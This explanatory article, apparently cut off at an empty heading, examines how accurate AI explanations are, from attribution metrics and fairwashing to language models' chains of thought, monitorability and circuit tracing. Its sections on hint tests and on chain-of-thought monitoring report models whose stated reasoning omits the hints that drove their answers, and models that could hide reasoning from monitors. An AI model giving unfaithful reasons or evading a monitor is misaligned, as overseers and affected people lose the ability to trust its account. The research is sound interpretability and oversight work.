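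Klein and colleagues ran the largest comparison for images and 3D data, testing 17 methods with 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations. They checked whether metrics for the same quality ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. On ordinary images, the metrics mostly agreed about some methods, including a version of SHAP. For four others, the metrics were significantly more consistent than chance in only about 27% of cases, so a researcher who used one or two metrics could have made those methods look good or bad by choosing different ones. The best method overall was Expected Gradients, which none of the related studies they reviewed had examined.

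Newer benchmarks do not share a standard measure of accuracy. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small tests for feature attribution, discusses infidelity as a measure of accuracy and max-sensitivity as a measure of robustness. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead uses artificial data for which researchers can determine which features influenced the model. Shanklin and colleagues express eight existing criteria in a common mathematical form and prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three.

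No metric for explanation accuracy has become standard. A reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. A lender following it would publish each result with the reference applicant, the method used to remove features and the score of a random explanation, because changing any of these can change which explanation looks accurate.

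## Why is explanation accuracy so hard to verify?

Every metric for explanation accuracy depends on an assumption that can fail. Some of the difficulty is technical, and better methods have reduced it. The rest comes from summarizing a complicated model in a few numbers or sentences.

### No ground truth

Researchers seldom know what a model relies on, but they can train one that must rely on known information and then check whether an explanation method identifies it.

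In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ran such planted-answer tests on photographs of birds. They gave each picture one of two labels at random, then altered part of every picture that had one of those labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. Because the labels were random, a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. An accurate saliency map for one of these 70 should put nearly all its weight on the altered area, but none of the five methods tested produced such maps consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69% of the weight on altered areas that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would have put about 40% there.

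They ran a similar test on beer reviews, again with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the others. The network learned to use these articles and predicted the label correctly more than 97% of the time. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of a text, as an explanation. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words, even though the network relied on them.

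Researchers who plant a feature to test explanations can easily choose one that the model doesn't need. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) built an early benchmark from models whose important features were supposedly known in advance. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained to recognize backgrounds could do so from the background alone and ignore the planted object that is supposed to matter. Training on random labels solves this problem but makes the test less realistic, because the networks trained this way had a single strong clue, while a real lending model combines many weak ones.

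In such tests the researcher also knows what to look for, which an engineer checking a new model does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the engineer's situation. They trained faulty networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a mark, such as a text tag, to the pictures of one class. They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. These are the similarities for dog photographs containing the tag, where 1 means identical:

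| Method | Faulty network, which relies on the tag | Sound network, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have thought a working network was faulty. The gap was wider for X-rays of hands, at 0.67 compared with 0.46 for integrated gradients.

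The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been warned about the flaw in a faulty classifier, its median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with the method that measures a network's reliance on a concept the user names, but stayed at 3 with the other two.

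Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, a perfect map scored 1.000 on one of them and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. They instead trained a second program to tell faulty networks from sound ones by their explanations. On simple artificial images, it was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the explanation method and the flaw, compared with 50% for guessing. So the explanations did contain information about the flaw, often in a form that people could not see. But the program had learned from dozens of networks with that same flaw, and an engineer facing an unknown flaw has no such examples.

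Failing a planted-answer test is a better guide to how a method will do on real models than passing one. A method that misses the only clue a network uses is unlikely to do well when there are fifty, but one that finds a watermark may still miss a blur. Zhou and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the type of alteration. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic data instead of altered photographs. It acknowledges that its settings may look primitive next to real ones, but defends them as a laboratory for testing methods before people rely on them. Zhou and colleagues similarly advise developers to do a "dry run" on models that must use a known feature before they explain the real one. A lender could do this cheaply, and it would at least rule out the worst methods.

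### Inputs the model has never seen

Deletion tests can create unrealistic cases in loan data as well as in images. If a tester replaces a 60-year-old applicant's age with 19 and changes nothing else, the model scores a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The ROAR test of Hooker and colleagues avoids this problem by retraining the model on the altered data, but it then tests a different model from the one being explained, and it requires many training runs.

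Yao Rong and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that requires less computation, called Remove and Debias, or ROAD. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, which makes the picture look less strange and lets researchers test the original model without retraining it. They reported that ROAD used up to 99% less computation than retraining. They also found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the label. For example, if an explanation method always deletes the outline of a bird, a retrained network can recognize the bird from the hole. Filling the hole smoothly makes its shape harder to detect.

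But the replacement values then affect the test result. A deleted pixel can be estimated from its neighbors, which usually resemble it, but the columns of a loan application have no such neighbors. The lender would have to estimate a deleted income from the applicant's job, age and ZIP code. A poor estimate would create another applicant with an unlikely combination of values. A very good one would restore the information that the test was supposed to remove, and income would look unimportant even if the model depended on it.

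### Methods that disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

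The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had the same word in the same position for less than 10% of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, was 0.001. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features, and possibly when the models were more complex.

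A majority vote among methods would not solve this. On data about criminal defendants, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with another method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Methods that do similar calculations will agree whether or not they are right, so the type of calculation with the most versions would win the vote.

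Practitioners don't have a better rule for choosing between conflicting explanations either. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

Conflicts between explanation methods may not matter to the people who use the system. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians alerts from a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead, along with the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of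 the second method's factors matched it. For another, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians did not see such conflicts as a major concern, as long as the alerts were accurate.

This is a reasonable attitude toward a tool with a long record of accurate alerts, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the alert was right. A clinician at the bedside doesn't yet know whether an alert is right, and may be reading the explanation to find out. Even the factor that matched the alarm may not be what the model relied on, since a model can predict a fall in blood pressure from other signs.

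### What the scores cannot settle

Methods can disagree without any of them being miscalculated, because a score may not answer the question that the reader has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, proved this for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods have two properties. They are complete, meaning that the scores φ of all features add up to the gap between the model's output f for this case x and its average output for a set of reference cases:

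Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the reference cases

They are also linear. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

A made-up example shows the problem with completeness. Two models decide on loans using income alone. The applicant earns $50,000, and the two reference cases are people who earn $20,000 and $100,000.

| Income | Chance of approval, Model A | Chance of approval, Model B |
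|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (reference) | 0% | 60% |
| $50,000 (applicant) | 50% | 50% |
| $100,000 (reference) | 60% | 0% |
| Average of the references | 30% | 30% |
| **Score for income** | **+20 points** | **+20 points** |

Income is the only feature, so any complete attribution method must assign it all 20 points in both models. Yet a raise would help the applicant under Model A and hurt her under Model B. For Model B, the negative gradient at $50,000 and the positive SHAP value are both correct.

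The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two conditions. The feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some reference cases must lie outside the range of changes she is asking about. The model must also belong to a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near her and quite differently further off, as neural networks of moderate size can. Suppose she wants to use the scores to tell models in which more income helps from models in which it hurts. Whatever rule she uses, let sensitivity be its worst-case chance of being right about the first type and specificity its worst-case chance for the second. Then

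sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½ = 1. No rule based on these scores can therefore guarantee anything better than guessing.

The problem also occurs in ordinary neural networks, not only in a worst case like Model B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested such networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They checked whether the scores indicated which direction to change a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The theorem does not cover very simple models, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for one family of simple curves the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

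The theorem leaves several things possible. All these methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. One can also put the question to the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the tester wants to catch any effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, the chance of catching it is at least

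1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. If L is 1, ε is 1% and δ is 5%, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially when several features can change together, and ten features already need roughly 20,000. That is still affordable for a credit model, though not for a photograph with 50,000 pixels.

Another approach is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features individually can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but it also proves a positive result for group scores.

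### Models built to pass the test

An explanation may also be wrong because the developer wants it to be. Dylan Slack and others showed that a developer can make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations by building a model that behaves differently on the artificial cases these methods generate. Phillips and colleagues also describe "fairwashing", in which someone presents simple, readable models that look much fairer than the unfair model they imitate. Because the imitation is close, measuring surrogate fidelity offers little protection against fairwashing.

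The best defense is to give auditors records of real decisions, which metrics such as AXE can use, and let them choose their own tests. But an auditor who can only send queries through the company's interface has to trust that the system behind it treats those queries like real applications. An outside audit of explanations therefore needs both a good metric and evidence about which system the company actually runs.

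### No fixed level of detail

Even an honest lender with full access has to decide how much an explanation may leave out, and NIST's flexible approach to accuracy sets no pass mark. Phillips and colleagues quote Adrian Weller, who wants explanations to convey a true understanding "without hiding important details" and compares this to a witness's oath to tell the whole truth. No explanation short enough to be useful can literally tell the whole truth, so somebody has to judge which details are important.

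Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as something an explanation either has or lacks. Explanations simplify the model, so each will be wrong somewhere. If one counterexample is enough to reject a method, every method can be rejected, and the test doesn't help researchers choose among them. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks, and kinds of input.

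The last part of their proposal matters most in lending. Suppose a short list of rules stands in for a credit model and agrees with it on 890 of 900 clear cases but only 60 of 100 cases close to the cutoff. Overall fidelity is 95%, but fidelity is only 60% for the applicants whose decisions could most easily have gone the other way. Reporting both figures is better than reporting either alone.

Explanation accuracy is a matter of degree, but a regulator who has to accept or reject an explanation still needs a threshold. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, that threshold depends on how the explanation will be used rather than on the metric. An explanation that is accurate enough for finding bugs may be far too inaccurate for a refusal letter.

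### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a completely accurate post-hoc explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original. A less accurate explanation is wrong about some cases, and the reader can't tell which. With a self-interpretable model, an auditor can compare a stated reason with the actual rule.

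How much a readable model reduces decision accuracy depends on the data. Rudin and colleagues found that three short rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts have used. In the pneumonia study that Broniatowski describes, a readable model that adds up separate effects did slightly better than a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Both cases involve tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, like most credit data. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that even neural networks often learn quite simple rules from such tables, which would help explain why readable models perform comparably on them.

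A readable form is less of an advantage with images, where single pixels mean little. Rudin's group built a classifier that compares parts of a bird picture with stored examples. It was up to about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks, and it still relied on an unreadable network to determine which parts look alike. No readable model comes close to a large language model at answering questions in ordinary prose. Rudin's advice is therefore strongest for loans and sentencing, NIST's standard examples, and is of little use to someone who needs a chatbot.

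Even when a model is readable, some questions remain unanswered. The earlier rule about debt and credit history, for example, does not determine which problem was the main reason when an applicant has both.

### Explaining without opening the model

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell took a different approach in 2017, proposing counterfactual explanations, which need not reveal how the model works. NIST's account of their position appears to contain a misprint. According to the final report, they argue that explanations "do need to meet the explanation accuracy property", but the August 2020 draft had a "not" in that sentence. The draft's wording fits the next sentence in both versions, which gives their view that counterfactuals are sufficient.

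But a counterfactual must still be accurate. It makes a narrower claim, which the lender can check by running the model on the changed input. This doesn't require a list of true reasons, retraining or a choice among scoring methods. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing, and it can expose a false explanation. If a model uses only ZIP codes, for example, the test will show that changing an applicant's income doesn't change the decision.

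Omissions are harder to catch because a loan refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to report. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that using these explanations in the real world involves such subjective choices. NIST mentions that Wachter and colleagues tested how far a counterfactual lies from the original case, but that distance depends on the scale someone picked. For example, the lender has to decide whether $3,000 of debt is a bigger change than two years of credit history.

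A lender could also exploit the choice of explanation. Suppose its model weighs both debt and ZIP code, and an applicant would have got the loan with either $3,000 less debt or an address in a different ZIP code. A letter that cites only her debt is true, she can act on it, and it passes any test that consists of running the model. But it omits the effect of her ZIP code, which a regulator would most want to know about.

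## Are the reasons a language model gives for its answers accurate?

The reasons a language model gives for its answers often leave out something that changed the answer, and sometimes they are false. Users can now ask a chatbot why it advised against a loan, challenge the reply and get a longer one. In 2021, NIST knew of no system that offered this kind of two-way exchange. Further conversation doesn't solve the accuracy problem, though, because each new reply also needs checking.

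A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text so far. It can give reasons after its answer, as an account of what it did, or before its answer, as step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought.

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it generates new text. It can reuse some of the numbers it computed while producing the answer, so the explanation can be accurate. But training mostly rewards replies that people find plausible and helpful, and developers rarely have a record of the model's true reasons to train it on. Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. The model estimated the total and worked out the last digit in parallel, but its explanation described carrying the one.

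A chain of thought can be part of the computation, since the model reads each step before it writes the next. But the network also does a lot of computation between one token and the next that the text doesn't show. It may arrive at an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, which should usually change the answer if it depends on the written steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes their results and reports that models could still reach the correct answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such experiments and notes that how faithfully a chain of thought reflects the model's reasoning depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

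Many chatbots show users only a summary of the chain of thought, and this summary may also be inaccurate. The final answer can also differ from the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap in open-weight models. A bank that reports a test of its chatbot's reasons should therefore specify which of these texts it tested.

### The hint test

The standard test resembles the planted-answer tests of saliency maps. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint.

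In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that biased them toward particular answers, then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the bias. In one version, the prompt began with solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). Across 13 tasks, such biases lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

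The researchers also gave the models short stories about two people, with weak evidence about which of them had done something wrong, and then swapped the evidence between the two. In their explanations, the models sometimes treated a detail as decisive against one person but unimportant against the other, in line with a stereotype that the explanations never mentioned.

Neither of those older models had the extensive training in step-by-step reasoning that later "reasoning models" received. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint, including a professor's opinion and a message that gave the answer and said it had been obtained through unauthorized access. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did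 so 39% of the time.

These figures include a correction for chance, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose that, after the researchers add hints to a set of four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times and to one of the two other new options 40 times. If random switches are spread evenly, about 20 of the 200 were random too, and the hint caused the other 180. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 63 cases, the rate is 63/180, or 35%, rather than 63/200. In general, the raw rate is divided by

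α = 1 − q/((n − 2)p)

where n is the number of options, p is the share of switches to the hinted answer and q is the share of switches to any other new answer.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a hinted answer, even when that answer was wrong. The model learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings the hint appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Longer reasoning was not necessarily more accurate. Claude's chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,439 when they included it.

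Other researchers found higher rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, report that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. They suspect that ordinary models do worse partly because developers train them with reward models, programs that score replies by how much people would like them. *Lie to Me* also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 nearly always acknowledged harmful hints and almost never helpful ones. Together, the three studies give very different rates for one model:

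| Study | What the researchers planted | How often DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | Under 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Six types of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Cues in exam questions | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful hints | 94.6% |

A vendor could truthfully quote any of these numbers, but a rate measured on exam questions is poor evidence of how often a model's stated reasons would include an applicant's ZIP code when the model had used it.

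### Contradictions without hints

Hints are artificial, and a model might give accurate reasons when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasons in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and at least one chain of thought must have supported a wrong answer. To rule out random errors, they repeated the questions and counted a pair only if the contradiction was consistent and fit a general tendency to answer yes or to answer no.

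GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with step-by-step reasoning on, on 0.04%. These rates are not directly comparable with the far worse ones from hint tests, because they are shares of all question pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed. The method also catches a false reason only if it produces a contradiction, so it would miss a model that consistently preferred applicants from certain ZIP codes and always cited their steady income.

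### What an unmentioned hint proves

A model's explanation can omit a hint without being false. The hint might lead the model to recheck its work and find a sound argument for the hinted answer, and that argument could then be what determines its answer. The explanation would be incomplete but true. This is a good objection to treating every omission as a fabrication. The objection is weaker when the hint points to a wrong answer, because the model then has to produce a faulty argument for it. It hardly applies to Turpin's stories, where the model counted the same detail against only one of two people.

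Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that tests of this kind check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. A model could also pass by mentioning every hint in its prompt, including those it ignored.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI use a second language model, the monitor, to judge from the reasoning whether, for example, a hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. If the reasoning mentioned every hint, whether or not it influenced the answer, and the monitor therefore flagged every answer, the score would be zero.

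Researchers who tested leading models found that most were monitorable, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning typically made them more so. They also consider proof of complete faithfulness unnecessary for most practical purposes. That may be right for someone watching for misbehavior, who needs only enough clues to raise an alarm, but an applicant who has been refused needs the stated reason to be true.

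### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without one. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the written steps are much harder to fake when the model needs them to do the task. Hint tests mostly use simple hints like "the answer is B", which a model can follow without writing anything. In the same year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the models' reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hints.

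*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replies that necessity comes in levels. It also separates "process" (what steps a model took) from "influence" (why it gave an answer). For example, a model deciding on a loan may have to write out a long calculation of whether the applicant can afford the repayments. But it can assume a higher interest rate for some ZIP codes without explaining why, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

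Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, probably succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median prediction was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly all the tasks they tested. The time a person needs to assess an ordinary loan application could easily fall within that range.

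In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that initial training that makes models better at predicting text also improves their ability to reason without writing out the steps. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction, since it also tends to make a model more capable in general.

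Wang and colleagues also studied controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), researchers gave 13 models problems along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) cut controllability by more than a factor of ten in one small model. In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they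 become more intelligent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

### Can models report their own internal states?

A model could explain itself accurately if it had some access to its own workings. To test for this access, researchers need to know what is inside the model, so they insert known content themselves.

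In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added that pattern while the model was handling an unrelated prompt, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept only about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its correct answers were not guesswork.

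In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal state, which is a real form of access, but the reason it gave was false.

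A study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), *Self-Interpretability*, is closer to the lender's problem. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as loans or apartments using randomly chosen weights for each feature. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how heavily it weighed each feature, the model gave figures that correlated with the true weights at about 0.54. After the model was trained to report its weights accurately, the correlation rose to about 0.74, including for choices it had not practiced on. That is well above chance, and it suggests that developers can train models to explain their choices more accurately when they know the true weights. But a correlation of 0.74 still allows serious mistakes about any one feature, and nobody knows the true weights in a model that learned to make lending decisions from ordinary text.

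### People's accounts of their own decisions

Phillips and colleagues call people's explanations of their own judgments unreliable, partly because of choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choices they never made. In one experiment that NIST cites, Lars Hall and colleagues had shoppers taste two jams and pick a favorite. The researchers then secretly swapped the jams and asked the shoppers to taste their favorite again and explain their choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Psychologists call people's mistaken faith in such self-reports the introspection illusion.

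In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson ran what was in effect a hint test on people. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings that were actually identical. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Turpin's models similarly favored option (A) and gave other reasons for their answers.

Some of NIST's evidence is less convincing. Phillips and colleagues mention that neural markers of a decision can appear up to 10 seconds before a person is aware of it. But in the best-known study of this kind, brain scans predicted which of two buttons people would press only about 60% of the time. A person could also accurately explain a decision afterward even if it began outside their awareness.

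Explaining can also make people's decisions worse. Experts' skills become automatic and hard to put into words, and having to verbalize them can interfere with judgment. Language models generally benefit from writing out their steps, so asking one for its reasoning generally doesn't make its answers worse.

People are better at judging how likely they are to be right than at explaining their decisions. They are poor at estimating how their ability compares with other people's, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts its accuracy better than chance. An eyewitness's confidence, for example, is informative if questioning has not contaminated the memory and little time has passed. It may therefore be more useful to ask a loan officer "How sure are you about this applicant?" than "Why did you refuse her?"

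Phillips and colleagues offer human performance as a benchmark for AI explanations but leave open whether machines should have to beat it. Matching people would be a low bar for accuracy, since people can't reliably explain their own decisions. Institutions also don't rely on people's introspection alone. Courts can review whether a judge's stated reasons support the ruling without knowing what the judge was thinking. To detect discrimination in hiring without relying on employers' explanations, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under different names. Those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks.

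A bank can test a language model's stated reasons by submitting the same loan application a thousand times with different ZIP codes. This is easier than testing a loan officer, who would remember the earlier versions. If the model's recommendations change with the ZIP code but its stated reasons never mention it, the bank has good evidence that those reasons are incomplete. The test can detect only the influence of factors that someone thought to vary.

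## Can looking inside a model show whether an explanation is accurate?

Looking inside a model can show that a stated reason is probably false, and it can support a partial account of how the model produced one output. Researchers can't yet use it to show that an account is complete or that no other account fits.

Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to trace a model's computation back from an output, which might reveal a factor that no tester thought to vary. Researchers look for features, which here means patterns of activity inside the model that represent something recognizable, rather than inputs such as income. They then look for circuits, which are groups of components that work together to produce a behavior. Single neurons, the model's basic computing units, are a poor basis for explanations because most respond to many unrelated concepts.

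Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing part of it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for Texas that seemed to link Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although they also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

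### How circuit tracing works

The researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in full. It has five steps:

1. **Train a substitute.** Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and usually a second part, the MLP, which processes the information at each word. The researchers train a program called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features, few of which are active at once. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
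2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They swap the transcoder in for the MLPs, copy the original model's attention patterns, and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. **Draw an attribution graph.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The arrow from a feature s to a later node t has the strength aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the weight connecting the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
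4. **Prune and label.** A program removes the least influential nodes, typically about nine in ten, which costs about 20% of the explained behavior. The researchers name the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
5. **Intervene.** They suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the error terms guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Evidence that the graph is right comes from the last step, not from this match.

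### What the model did and what it said it did

Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is the clearest case of one that failed such a check. The explanation described carrying the one, but Haiku computed the sum along two parallel paths. In the graph, the path that estimates the total ends in a feature for sums near 92. The path for the last digit contains a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5. Together the two paths produce 95.

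The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation where Haiku gave its explanation, and found the same features. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9, but the paths the researchers describe include no carrying.

Interventions mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model kept the same tens digit but answered 98, as if it had added ones digits of 9 and 9. By that logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from ones digits of 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

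A hint test can show that a model's stated reasons leave something out. Tracing a model's internal computation can also show what the model did instead, and sometimes supports the model's account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude solved a problem requiring the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step in its written reasoning. When Claude said it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation. Finding a step is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because the method misses much of what the model does.

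### How much the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding a circuit takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Without error terms, the substitute only roughly matches the original model. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence. The normalized reconstruction error, which measures how far the transcoder's outputs are from the MLPs' outputs, was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

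The original method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also explains attention, without using a substitute model, which removes one source of error.

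### Checking the account itself

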